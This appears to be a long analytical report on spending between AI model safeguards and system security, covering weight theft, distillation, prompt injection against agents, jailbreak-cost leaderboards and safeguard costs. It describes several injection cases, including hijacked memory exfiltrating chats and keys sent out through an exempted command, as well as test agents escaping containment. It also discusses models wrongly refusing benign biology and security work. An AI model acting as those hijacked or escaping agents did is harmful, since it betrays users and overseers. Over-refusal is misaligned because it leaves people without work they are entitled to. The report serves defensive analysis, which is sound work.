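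A short lag also weakens the case for safeguards on the hosted model. If anybody can download an equally capable model that doesn't refuse harmful requests, a jailbreak of the hosted one adds little danger. Google's framework lowers both the recommended weight security and the required safeguards when similar models are available with weaker protection. So the lag affects how much a developer should spend on weight security and safeguards combined more than how it should divide the money between them. If the lag is short, some of that money might do more good spent on patching software or preparing for attacks.

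### Copying a model through its own interface

A competitor can also acquire much of a model's ability without access to the weights, through distillation, which means training its own model on the original's answers. Isolated networks and guarded buildings don't prevent this, because the model is answering queries as it does for any customer.

Distillation, unlike weight theft, has already led to public accusations on a large scale. Just Security reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. In September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies and, according to CyberScoop, described distillation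 as the core of their development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

The accusers are the companies' competitors and a rival government, and the agencies may have relied on the developers' own records. The counts also measure only how much the companies asked, which doesn't show how much their models learned. A White House memo covered in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) claimed only that the resulting models "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost.

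A distilled model imitates the original and may be worse at difficult tasks. Anthropic argues, according to Fox News, that such models are also unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. If the copier then publishes its model's weights, as several Chinese developers do, distillation also shortens the time before public models catch up with the original, and that lag is what makes keeping the original's weights secret valuable.

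Copying a model through conversations calls for different defenses than theft of its weights. Anthropic's figures come to about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could easily reach, so a limit on each account has to be strict to matter. A limit of 100 would have forced the copiers to open 160,000 accounts, but it would also have annoyed many real customers. Identity checks and a search for accounts that behave alike seem more promising. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, suggests that developers may be able to stop direct campaigns fairly easily. It is harder to stop a company from buying other people's conversations with the model, since the developer sees only ordinary use.

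Suppose a developer has a 0.95 chance of keeping its weights and a 0.5 chance of avoiding a successful distillation campaign. If a distilled copy were as good as a stolen one, the developer would have a 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475 chance of keeping the model's abilities exclusive. Perfect weight security would raise this only to 0.5, while halving the risk of distillation would raise it to 0.71. A distilled copy is usually worth less than the real weights, so the true difference between the two improvements is smaller. But a developer that has reached SL3 should still compare the costs of SL4 and better account checks before buying either.

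Competitors can also steal the knowledge of how to build a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* identifies 44 ways to obtain such knowledge, some of which take only a short conversation or a glance at a screen. The thief would still have to pay for the computing power to train a model, and that expense protects developers from criminals much better than from states.

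## Agents and integrations: when the model is the way in

If the furniture shop's agent can send refunds, a thief can try to steal the shop's money through it, without the shop's API key or any model's weights. An agent reads outside material such as emails, reviews and web pages, and acts with the permissions of the person or company it works for. Anyone who can put text where the agent will read it can try to use those permissions through prompt injection. As in the earlier case of refund fraud, the attack has to get past both the model and the permission layer.

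Each integration can add risk in two ways. Connecting the agent to a review site lets more strangers leave instructions for it, and connecting it to a payment service gives a hijacked agent more ways to do damage.

### Attempts, success rate and damage

The expected loss from hijacking is

attempts × success rate × average damage per success.

Safety training and classifiers lower the success rate, while permissions limit the damage.

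Suppose strangers hide instructions in 10,000 of the emails and reviews that the shop's agent reads in a year, and 0.2% of these attempts work. If each of the 20 successes produces one $50 refund, the most the agent can issue, the shop expects to lose $1,000. Halving the success rate would leave 10 refunds of $50, and halving the refund limit would leave 20 refunds of $25. Either change cuts the expected loss to $500, so the shop should choose the one that costs less.

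Halving the attack success rate and halving the data an attack can expose are no longer equally valuable when the damage can happen only once. Suppose the agent can also read the whole customer table, and a leak would cost the shop $100,000 whether one attacker copies the table or twenty do. With 10,000 attempts at a 0.2% success rate, at least one success is practically certain. Halving that rate still leaves the chance of a leak above 99.99% and reduces the expected loss by less than $5. Halving the number of records the agent can read reduces it by about $50,000, if the loss is proportional to the number of records. To save as much by improving the model, the shop would have to cut the success rate by a factor of about 29.

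This depends on the number of attempts. If strangers try only 100 times a year, the chance of a leak is 18%, and halving the success rate lowers it to 10%. The two purchases are then nearly equal again.

The shop can also keep most attempts away from agents with valuable permissions. Suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 attempts arrive in product reviews and 2,000 in suppliers' emails. If one agent summarizes the reviews but can't send refunds, and a second agent handles the suppliers' emails and can send them, only 2,000 attempts can lead to a refund. The expected loss from refunds falls from $1,000 to $200, with the same model and the same limit. But if the first agent passes its summaries to the second, they may contain the hidden instructions.

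### Treating the model as untrusted

The position paper *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares the model to an unknown program and assumes that an attacker may control what the model does. The designer's job is then to make sure a hijacked model can't do much. The paper takes its principles from decades of work on operating systems, browsers and phones.

Least privilege means giving each component only the permissions its task needs. An agent that answers questions about deliveries shouldn't be able to send refunds. Complete mediation means that every action goes through a permission check. If the shop's permission layer limits refunds but not gift vouchers, a hijacked agent can give the money away as vouchers. Information flow control restricts where data can go after the agent has read it. The agent may need a customer's address to book a delivery, but a flow rule would stop it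 from emailing the address to a stranger.

The paper tests these principles on eleven attacks that security researchers demonstrated against real agents. By its count, all eleven involved a failure of information flow, six a failure of least privilege, and three a failure of complete mediation.

One of the eleven concerned the "Memories" feature of ChatGPT's Mac app, which stores a user's preferences for later conversations. Instructions hidden in a document or website could get into this store and make the app send everything the user discussed from then on to the attacker's server. The app treated its memory as trustworthy, so material from strangers should never have been able to change it. The app could also contact any server, whether or not the user's request called for it, and nothing stopped it from sending private conversations to an unknown one. In terms of the loss formula, a single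 successful attack kept doing damage until somebody noticed.

In another case, the target was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It asked for a person's approval before running many of the commands that could send data to unknown places, but its developers had exempted one that looked harmless. Instructions hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and use that command to send them off the machine. The agent had access to more commands than its task required. A rule about where secrets may go would have been safer than a list of risky commands, because it wouldn't depend on anyone anticipating every risky command.

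A sufficiently robust model would also have stopped both attacks, but the paper gives two reasons not to rely on one. Instructions in ordinary language are ambiguous, so a model that has to work out what its user authorized will sometimes get it wrong. A model's behavior can also change from one run to the next, or after a small change in the input, whereas a fixed rule gives the same answer every time. Adding a second model as a guard doesn't remove the problem, because attackers have found inputs that get past both. The paper conjectures that persistent attackers will always get around defenses that depend on a model telling instructions apart from data.

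The eleven cases are weaker evidence for this than they may appear. Ten come from one security blog, Embrace The Red, which the paper also lists as an author affiliation. The cases show that the attacks were possible, but not how often they would succeed. All eleven date from 2024 or 2025, and developers have since trained newer models to resist such attacks.

### What the developers' own tests show

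Developers publish a new model's test results in a document called a system card. Anthropic's cards give the most detailed figures on prompt injection, and the best of those figures are hard to reconcile with the view that model-level safeguards are a poor use of effort.

The February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows that an attacker's chance of success depends heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment, even without extra safeguards. When the agent operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These percentages equal 11 and 8 out of 14, and Anthropic's later cards describe 14 scenarios for this kind of test, so the safeguards probably stopped the attacker in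 only three more scenarios.

The graphical result also shows that attempts aren't independent. If each attempt had a separate 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would have a 79% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts, and would be nearly certain to succeed well before 200. Some scenarios were evidently easy to break, while others withstood every attempt. Multiplying the number of attempts by the average success rate still gives the right number of successes, but it can badly overstate the chance that any particular agent is compromised.

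Later models did much better in the browser, where an agent is exposed to whatever a website contains. In the tests below, professional attackers' injections were tried ten times in each scenario, and the percentages are shares of all attempts.

| Model | Scenarios | Success rate, model alone | Success rate, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 129 | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| Opus 5 | 129 | 3.7% | 0% |
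| Fable 5 | 110 | 6.0% | 0.09% |
| Fable 5.1 | 110 | 2.6% | 0% |

The Opus 4.8 figures come from its May 2026 card, as reported in VentureBeat's comparison of developers. When Anthropic retested the model with its strongest safeguards for the Opus 5 card, only one scenario broke, a rate of 0.08%. The Fable figures come from Anthropic's September card for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 followed in November, and Mowshowitz (2026) reviews its card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

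The strongest safeguards in Anthropic's products are two classifiers, one that scans incoming material for hidden instructions and one that blocks actions that look dangerous. Both judge content, so they count as model-level safeguards. They are also fairly recent. In browser tests of Opus 4.5, Anthropic found that its original safeguards lowered the attacks' success rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while improved ones lowered it to 1.4%.

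For Opus 4.8, the safeguards cut the success rate by a factor of 63. To reduce its expected loss from refunds by the same factor through permissions, the furniture shop would have to lower its $50 limit to 79 cents, and few agents would still be useful after a cut that large.

But the shop wouldn't automatically get this protection. According to VentureBeat, the 0.5% rate applied to Anthropic's own browser products, and customers who used Opus 4.8 through the API got the model without those safeguards. In 10,000 attempts like those in the test, there would be 50 successes with the safeguards and 3,150 without them. A company should find out which rate applies to the version it is buying, and may have to add its own classifiers.

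A shop can also choose a more robust model. Gray Swan, a security company that tests AI models, measured how often an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts, using attacks from public competitions. In results published in September, the rate was 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 9.2% for the best model from another developer, while most of the others fell between 24% and 53%. Some of those models may have been tested with extra safeguards and others without, so the gaps are approximate. Still, a shop choosing between two similarly priced models may be able to cut its risk several-fold without any engineering.

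Results from different developers' own tests are much harder to compare. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models followed hidden instructions in 2.9% to 3.8% of attempts. The rate for Sol, one of the three, was about 0.05% when a user typed the attack directly into the chat. An earlier OpenAI card gave a single robustness score of 0.963 for one kind of integration, tested against known attacks. None of these results can be compared with Anthropic's browser figures, because the attackers, tasks and definitions of success all differ.

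### Why a fixed test can flatter a model

Attacks may still work sometimes even when a test measures a 0% success rate. All 1,290 attempts against Opus 5 in the browser failed, ten in each of 129 scenarios. If the true success rate were 0.2%, as in the shop's example, 1,290 independent attempts would all fail about 8% of the time. Ten attempts at one scenario tend to resemble each other, so the test provides less information than 1,290 independent attempts would. If we count scenarios instead, 0 successes out of 129 is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with up to 2.3% of such scenarios being breakable.

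A larger test would reduce that uncertainty, but it could still contain the wrong attacks. A fixed set consists of attacks that somebody has already found, often by trying them on an older model. The browser attacks in the Fable 5.1 card, for instance, came from tests against Opus 4.7. An attacker facing a newer model would keep the attacks that work on it and drop the rest.

Suppose 9,500 of the 10,000 attempts against the shop reuse known attacks, all of which fail, and 500 use new ones, of which 4% succeed. A test using only known attacks would show a 0% attack success rate, but the shop would still suffer 20 hijackings.

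Training can widen the gap. OpenAI built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and used its attacks to train GPT-5.6, which OpenAI says became "highly resistant" to them. One technique that had worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 worked less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. This is real progress, but a model trained against one attacker will do better against that attacker than against others.

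The clearest demonstration comes from the Fable 5.1 card. Gray Swan had been testing Anthropic's models in 40 coding scenarios with an automated attacker. It then trained a stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, keeping the scenarios the same. "Probes" here are the classifiers that scan incoming material.

| Model | Earlier attacker, model alone | Earlier attacker, with probes | Stronger attacker, model alone | Stronger attacker, with probes |
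|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.7% | 0.4% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 2.1% | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 19.5% | 15.8% |

Opus 5 resisted 97% of attempts by the earlier attacker and 9% of attempts by the stronger one. It also appeared more robust than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker but less robust against the stronger one, so a company that chose between them based on the first test would have picked the model that did worse on the second.

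The probes also helped some models more than others. Against the stronger attacker, they cut the attack success rate by four-fifths for Opus 5 but by only a fifth for Sonnet 5. Most of the attacks that worked on Sonnet 5 seem to have evaded the probes too, which is the problem of layers that fail together.

When a separate classifier suspects that a request to Fable 5.1 involves hacking, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened for about 64% of requests in the test with the stronger attacker. Every successful attack went through Opus 4.8, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Those requests may have been easier, but the safeguard against dangerous help seems to have made hijacking more likely. The product was about as robust as the weaker of the two models that might answer.

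These tests can also make a model look worse than it is. The stronger attacker trained on the same scenarios it was later tested on, and had 200 attempts at each. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target agent is set up, and may get caught after a few failures. Anthropic therefore treats the high rates as the result of a stress test rather than a forecast.

One public challenge suggests that ordinary attackers do far less well. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) describes how Fernando Irarrázaval invited strangers to email an assistant running on Opus 4.6 and get it to reveal a secret. None of the 6,000 attempts succeeded. However, the assistant was explicitly instructed not to reveal credentials in response to anything in an email, so it had been warned about the exact attack it faced. Willison concludes that training has made prompt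 injection much harder, but still advises against building a product in which a successful attack could do irreversible damage, because a more skilled attacker might get through.

The test results partly support both sides. A persistent attacker with enough practice broke nearly every coding scenario, as one would expect from the position paper. But the safeguards still stopped most of that attacker's individual attempts, and they stop nearly all weaker ones. The shop needs a low average attack success rate when each success does little damage, as with $50 refunds. If a single success could cause the whole loss, the shop has to plan for the best attacker it is likely to meet, whose success rate may be far higher than the published one.

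### What permissions cost

Tighter permissions also take staff time, which the comparison of $50 and $25 refunds left out. Suppose the shop makes 1,000 honest refunds a year of between $25 and $50. Under the $25 limit, an employee would have to approve each one, at a cost of $2 in working time. The shop would pay $2,000 a year to avoid an expected loss of $500, so it should keep the $50 limit and look for a better classifier or another rule.

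Honest customers would hardly notice a rule that refunds may go only to the card that paid for the order, and a stranger who has bought nothing could not collect a refund by hijacking the agent. The least disruptive permissions to remove are those that legitimate tasks never use, and a company can often find them by checking which ones its agent hasn't used in the past few months.

After that, the rules get harder to write. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance. An agent gets its task in a sentence, such as "sort out the late orders", which may turn out to require the calendar, the delivery firm's website and a few refunds. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that the rules would have to change with each task, and that nobody yet has a reliable way to derive them from what the user typed. A rule against sharing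 sensitive data also needs a definition of "sensitive" that a computer can check. Existing tools usually use a language model to translate the instructions into formal rules and don't verify the result, so the system enforces the model's mistakes along with everything else.

Information flow control usually works by labeling each piece of data and carrying the labels along as the data moves. But a model mixes everything it reads, so the only safe assumption is that its output depends on all of it. Suppose the shop's agent reads a supplier's email, which is untrusted, and a customer's order, which is private. Everything it writes afterward is then treated as both untrusted and private, and a strict rule would stop it from telling the customer when her sofa will arrive. The shop can make exceptions, but writing safe ones is an old and unsolved problem in computer security.

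Asking a person to approve each risky step avoids some of these difficulties, but it takes up time the agent was supposed to save. People also approve steps without reading them, or turn the approval prompts off. One of the paper's eleven attacks worked only because the developer had already turned them off.

OpenAI offers this trade-off as a setting. eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection* describes a "Lockdown Mode" that limits or switches off risky features, such as web browsing. It suits someone who handles confidential files and can do without the web, but a shop can't use it for an agent that has to check delivery dates on other companies' websites.

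In return for limiting an agent's permissions, a company gets a kind of assurance that training can't provide. If it removes a permission and enforces the rule correctly, every action that was impossible before is still impossible, so tightening a rule never makes an agent less secure. Retraining doesn't guarantee this. According to VentureBeat, Opus 4.8 was worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, at resisting injection in coding. A company should therefore test again when it upgrades its model, but its refund limit stays in force whichever model it uses.

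A fixed rule also works without detecting the attack. In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection*, OpenAI observes that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble the tricks con artists play on people, rather than obvious commands to ignore earlier instructions. A classifier may not flag a polite email from a supplier explaining why a refund is overdue, but the refund limit still applies. In an attack on a vending-machine agent in OpenAI's office, GPT-Red got the agent to offer an item worth more than $100 for 50 cents. A minimum price set outside the model would have prevented that sale.

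### When the containment fails

The assurance depends on how good the enforcement is. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing with some model-level safeguards switched off got past their containment and compromised systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* considers the objection, based on this incident, that a capable enough agent will find a weakness in whatever confines it. It answers that the containment did not fully apply the principles, so the failure doesn't show that the principles are wrong. That is a fair answer, but someone who favors model-level safeguards could defend every successful injection the same way, by blaming incomplete training. Buyers depend on how well companies apply the principles in practice, and this incident happened at one of the best-funded AI developers in the world.

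The loss formula can include hijackings that also get past the shop's permission layer. Suppose one hijacking in a thousand does so and costs $100,000. With 20 hijackings a year, the shop expects to lose about $1,000 a year within the refund limit and another $2,000 beyond it.

| Improvement | Expected saving per year |
|---|---|
| Halve the refund limit | $500 |
| Halve the chance of getting past the permission layer | $1,000 |
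| Halve the model's success rate for attackers | $1,500 |

With perfect containment, halving the limit and halving the success rate were worth the same. Now halving the success rate is worth three times as much as halving the limit, because it also means fewer attempts to get past the permission layer. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and the real rate is unlikely to stay constant. A model that is better at finding flaws in software will also be better at finding them in its own restrictions if somebody hijacks it, so a company that upgrades its agent may need to strengthen the permission layer to keep the risk the same.

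## When model safeguards are the better purchase

A refund limit protects the furniture shop because it applies after the model has misbehaved but before any money leaves. Some harms have no later step where a limit could apply. If a user asks how to make a poison and the model explains it, the answer itself does the harm, and the product delivers it like any other reply.

### Authorized misuse

In authorized misuse, a paying customer asks the product for dangerous help through their own account. Securing the databases and API keys makes no difference to the answer, because the customer already has legitimate access.

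In September 2026, Anthropic published five likely examples of scientists using its Claude chatbot for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, counts state-backed research groups among the users. Such research can also have an innocent purpose, so the cases don't prove that anybody was building a weapon. They do suggest that checking customers' identities has limits, because a working scientist at a real institute would pass most such checks.

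In the Cognitive Revolution interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave cites a Cambridge study of the terrorist group Boko Haram. The group had used language models to develop explosives and had taught its cells how to jailbreak the models.

Account bans, a form of system security, can help after the fact, but only once the developer notices the misuse, usually by judging what the customer wrote. Bans are also easy to get around. Anthropic doesn't accept customers in China, yet everyone Gleave knows there has a Claude account, and resellers sell new accounts cheaply. Gleave would therefore require a minimum deposit. If each account allowed five attempts, as in the earlier example of stolen keys, someone making 500 attempts would have to deposit $10,000 at $100 per account.

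### Answers that harm the person asking

Model safeguards are also the main protection when nobody is attacking. For example, a person in crisis may tell a chatbot that their family is plotting against them, and the chatbot may agree. In a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) prioritize preventing harm to vulnerable users, including harm from models that reinforce harmful beliefs.

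Many people are exposed to this risk. The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a survey of 2,028 people in Britain, in which 33% had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year and 4% did so every day. If an app has a million such conversations a year and gives a harmful answer in one in a thousand, better training that halves the rate prevents 500 harmful answers a year. Securing the app's servers keeps the conversations private but doesn't prevent any of the harmful answers.

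Improvements may also last longer here than against jailbreaks, because a distressed user isn't searching for wording that defeats the latest training. It is less clear how much harm the training prevents, and Bengio and colleagues list real-world trials of mental-health effects among the research still needed.

### What the work has bought

For deliberate misuse, the best comparison of developers is FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which estimates what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four leading models reliably. The researchers collected 67 components of known jailbreaks, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 put together by an experienced tester.

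The team wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. They counted a jailbreak as "universal" if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one domain. To save money, they first tested each combination on only eight requests per domain. They then tried those that worked on at least half on 24 new requests, and tested the ones that passed that round on all 72.

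| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,000 |

The costs differ by more than a hundredfold, and they apply to an attacker assumed to have FAR.AI's software but little skill. The expert's choices raised the share of combinations that worked from 6% to 77% for Grok 4.5, and from 2% to 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

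The $14,000 figure is a lower bound that depends on the size of the test. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, one can be 95% confident that no more than about three in a thousand would. The bound is the cost of finding a jailbreak that rare. If the test had tried 10,000 combinations and none had worked, the bound would have been about $140,000. Readers therefore can't tell from the leaderboard which of the two strongest models is more robust, or how far either is above the bound.

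Gleave says a determined expert can still break Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in weeks. At $100 an hour, three weeks of full-time work would cost $12,000. Attacks that adapt to the model's replies work better against strong safeguards but cost more to run, and Timm and colleagues left them out.

The automated grader also missed 24% of the successful jailbreaks that human reviewers identified, though it counted only 2% of the failures as successes. Nobody checked whether the dangerous answers were correct. Jailbreaking can make a model less accurate, by up to 92% in one study that Gleave mentions, but newer research finds almost no such loss in the latest models.

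Biology was an exception to the ranking. The random search found no universal jailbreak for biological requests in any of the four models. (FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes a $58 attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain, but the full results don't support that claim.) The expert's combinations included ten universal biology jailbreaks for the previous version, Grok 4.3, but none for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 did no better than Grok 4.3.

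Gleave's explanation is that developers started with biology, where they had made most of their voluntary commitments, and that safeguards take about a year to mature. If so, two of the developers already knew how to build strong safeguards for one domain but had not yet built them for chemical weapons.

Newer models show a smaller gap on a different measure. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single attempt gets harmful help. On biological weapons, the chance was 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after 24 attempts on Astra and 11 on Neon. These rates are consistent with FAR.AI's results, because getting one harmful answer is much easier than finding a jailbreak that works on three-quarters of requests.

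### Effort, not capability

Safeguards were much weaker two years ago. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first model and more than seven hours in the second.

Part of that increase came from blocking old attacks. The first model had a publicly known weakness, but the expert had to invent a new jailbreak for the second. The Institute also chose one of the most heavily defended subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the Institute's work, Davies (2025) gives jailbreak times of about five hours for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harmful content. At the time of the report, the Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

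In one of the Institute's comparisons, more capable models weren't reliably harder to jailbreak. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness, and the Institute attributes most of the rest to how much effort developers put into their defenses. A developer with weak safeguards therefore can't expect its next model to be harder to jailbreak just because it is more capable.

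Gleave spent a decade arguing that attackers would keep the advantage, but now thinks defenders can win when attackers want a model's serious help with a weapon. Such help takes a long, detailed conversation. The model has to understand the harmful goal and keep helping for thousands of words, and a monitor can catch the exchange at any point. Gleave is more pessimistic about requests with both good and bad uses, which are common in cybersecurity.

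### What safeguards cost

Classifiers take computing power because they have to read the conversation too. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, described by Sharma, Tong and colleagues in 2025, added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) cut the classifiers' computation to a fortieth of what a single large classifier uses when it reads every exchange.

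Most of the reduction in computation comes from checking in two stages. For example, suppose a full check takes 50% as much computation as writing the answer. If a quick first check takes 0.5% as much and sends 2% of exchanges on for the full check, checking adds an average of 0.5% + 0.02 × 50% = 1.5%, instead of the 50% added by fully checking every exchange.

Some quick checks read the model's internal activity instead of its text. Gleave warns that safeguards built on the same internal signals are more likely to fail together, so a company that replaces an independent classifier with one of these checks saves money but may lose a layer of protection.

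Wrongly refused requests can be a bigger drawback than the computation. The first classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic, or 3,800 requests per million, and the newer system refused 0.05%, or 500 per million.

These averages don't show how unevenly refusals affect different users. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tests models on hazardous and benign biology questions written by specialists. In early November, the share of benign questions that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to only 57%. A furniture shop wouldn't notice these refusals, but a biology company might find the model useless. When Gleave asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the product treated this as a biology question and switched to an older model.

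In cybersecurity, a wrong refusal can weaken the surrounding system. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes a software team whose request for a security scan triggered Fable 5's safeguards. After OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face found that closed models wouldn't help with its defense and used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead. When a developer tightens its safeguards against hacking, its customers may have more trouble fixing their conventional security flaws.

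FAR.AI's leaderboard doesn't count refusals of harmless requests, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. Its data suggest that developers can reach similar robustness in different ways. When the team sent the harmful requests without any jailbreak, Fable 5's outer filters blocked all of them before the model wrote anything. For chemical threats, GPT-5.6 Sol's outer filters blocked less than 3%, and the model itself withheld the harmful help in the rest. A company choosing between the two models should therefore also test them on its customers' ordinary questions.

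The third cost is staff time. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of repeated testing and repair, and the work continues after release. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but outside researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. For some developers, a good reporting channel may be a cheaper improvement than another round of training.

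### Does hardening one model just move the attackers?

Even cheap and effective safeguards would be a poor purchase if attackers simply went elsewhere. This displacement argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People who want dangerous help don't care which model gives it.
2. Another model can give equally good help.
3. That model is easier to jailbreak.
4. People whom the first model refuses will find the second and use it.
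5. So making the first model more robust prevents no harm.

The third premise is true for most developers with strong safeguards. Besides FAR.AI's results, F5 Labs (2026), part of a company that sells security products, gave recent flagship models security scores ranging from 16 to 93. Their average capability scores varied much less, mostly between 38 and 53. GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, scored 51 for capability and 47 for security.

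The other premises are true only in part, and they can be combined in a simple formula. If s is the share of refused users who switch to another model, and q is how useful that model is to them compared with the first, the fraction of harm that hardening still prevents is

1 − s × q.

If 80% of blocked attackers switch to another model that is 70% as useful to them, hardening prevents 44% of the harm it would have prevented had nobody switched. A developer that expected to prevent $1 million of harm should then expect to prevent $440,000, and might do better to work on securing its servers. Switching cancels the whole benefit only if every blocked attacker switches and the other model is just as useful.

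Differences in capability lower q, the relative usefulness of the substitute model. Two models with similar average scores can differ in how well they design a weapon, and the best open models still trail the best closed ones by some months. The UK AI Security Institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models create an "adaptation buffer", a period for society to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. If the best substitute is only 20% as useful, hardening keeps 84% of its value even when 80% of users switch. The displacement argument is therefore weakest for the developer with the most capable model, and grows stronger as others catch up.

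The share of refused attackers who switch to another model, s, depends on who they are. A terrorist group that trains its members in jailbreaking will probably try several models. Somebody acting on impulse may stop at the first refusal, and a person in crisis isn't looking for a harmful answer. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* expects most refused attackers to keep trying, but notes that they may settle for something less severe or attract attention before they succeed. FAR.AI tested models, not attackers, so its results can't be used to estimate s.

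The developer with the weakest safeguards, however, has more reason to spend on improving them. Attackers whom other models refuse will turn to its model, so better safeguards there help against everyone who tries several models. The developer can also improve cheaply, because Timm and colleagues found that defenses already in use at other companies could prevent the weaknesses their work exposed.

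The argument also leaves out the developer's own losses. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later the US government restricted it because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, and the restrictions lasted until June 30, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. If an 18-day restriction costs a developer $5 million a day, safeguards that lower the chance of one by ten percentage points are worth $9 million to the developer, even if every attacker moves to another model. Lawsuits could also cost developers money. Timm and colleagues cite one in Florida that accuses OpenAI of letting ChatGPT help mass shooters, though a court may not make the company pay.

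### When something cheaper sets the price

For attackers who do switch models, dangerous help costs as much as the cheapest model that can provide it. FAR.AI's estimates for chemical threats show what this means for further hardening. These estimates are somewhat higher than the averages above because FAR.AI counts near-identical jailbreaks as one.

| Change | Cheapest universal jailbreak for chemical threats |
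|---|---|
| None | $102 (Grok 4.5) |
| Fable 5 becomes ten times harder to jailbreak | $102 (Grok 4.5) |
| Grok 4.5 becomes as robust as Fable 5 | $307 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both do | More than $14,200 |
| Both do, but an open model takes four hours of work at $100 an hour | $400 (open model) |

The last row is hypothetical, but Gleave says FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break an open-weight model. An attacker who could make do with an open model would therefore pay only about $300 more after both companies had fixed their safeguards, which would hardly stop a determined group. The fixes are valuable mainly against people who need something open models can't yet do, or who won't go to the trouble of using one. In biology, where all four hosted models cost more than $14,200 to break, an open model is already the cheapest option.

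A universal jailbreak only has to be found once. Whoever finds it can post it online, and anyone can then use it until the developer fixes it. If ten people a day use a posted jailbreak, fixing it in three days instead of thirty prevents 270 uses. Once a model is hard to jailbreak, fixing jailbreaks quickly may be worth more than making them even harder to find.

Stolen keys also make the price less of a deterrent, because FAR.AI's figures are charges for using the model, which a thief doesn't pay. A thief used $600,000 of credits on METR's account, enough for about 42 searches at $14,200 each. A developer whose model is already as robust as Fable 5 may therefore gain more from detecting such searches across its accounts than from doubling their cost.

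If criminals could buy a stolen key to a version of the model without safeguards for $2,000, raising the cost of jailbreaking the public version from $14,200 to $50,000 would not stop anyone able to buy the key. The developer should then put its next unit of effort into protecting those keys.

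## Who should do the work when several firms share one product

A developer can't protect all of those keys alone, because its customers and their vendors hold many of them. Most AI products depend on several companies. A developer trains the model, a host runs it, a tool maker supplies the connecting software, and an integrator, such as the furniture shop, builds the product that customers use. In the Fireworks breaches, Notion was the integrator and Fireworks the host. One company can have several of these roles, as Anthropic and OpenAI do when they host their own models.

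Each company pays for its own security, but a failure can hurt all of them. This again raises the problem of separate parties acting in their own interest. How the companies' efforts combine also depends on the task they share.

| Task | Who can do it | How the efforts combine |
|---|---|---|
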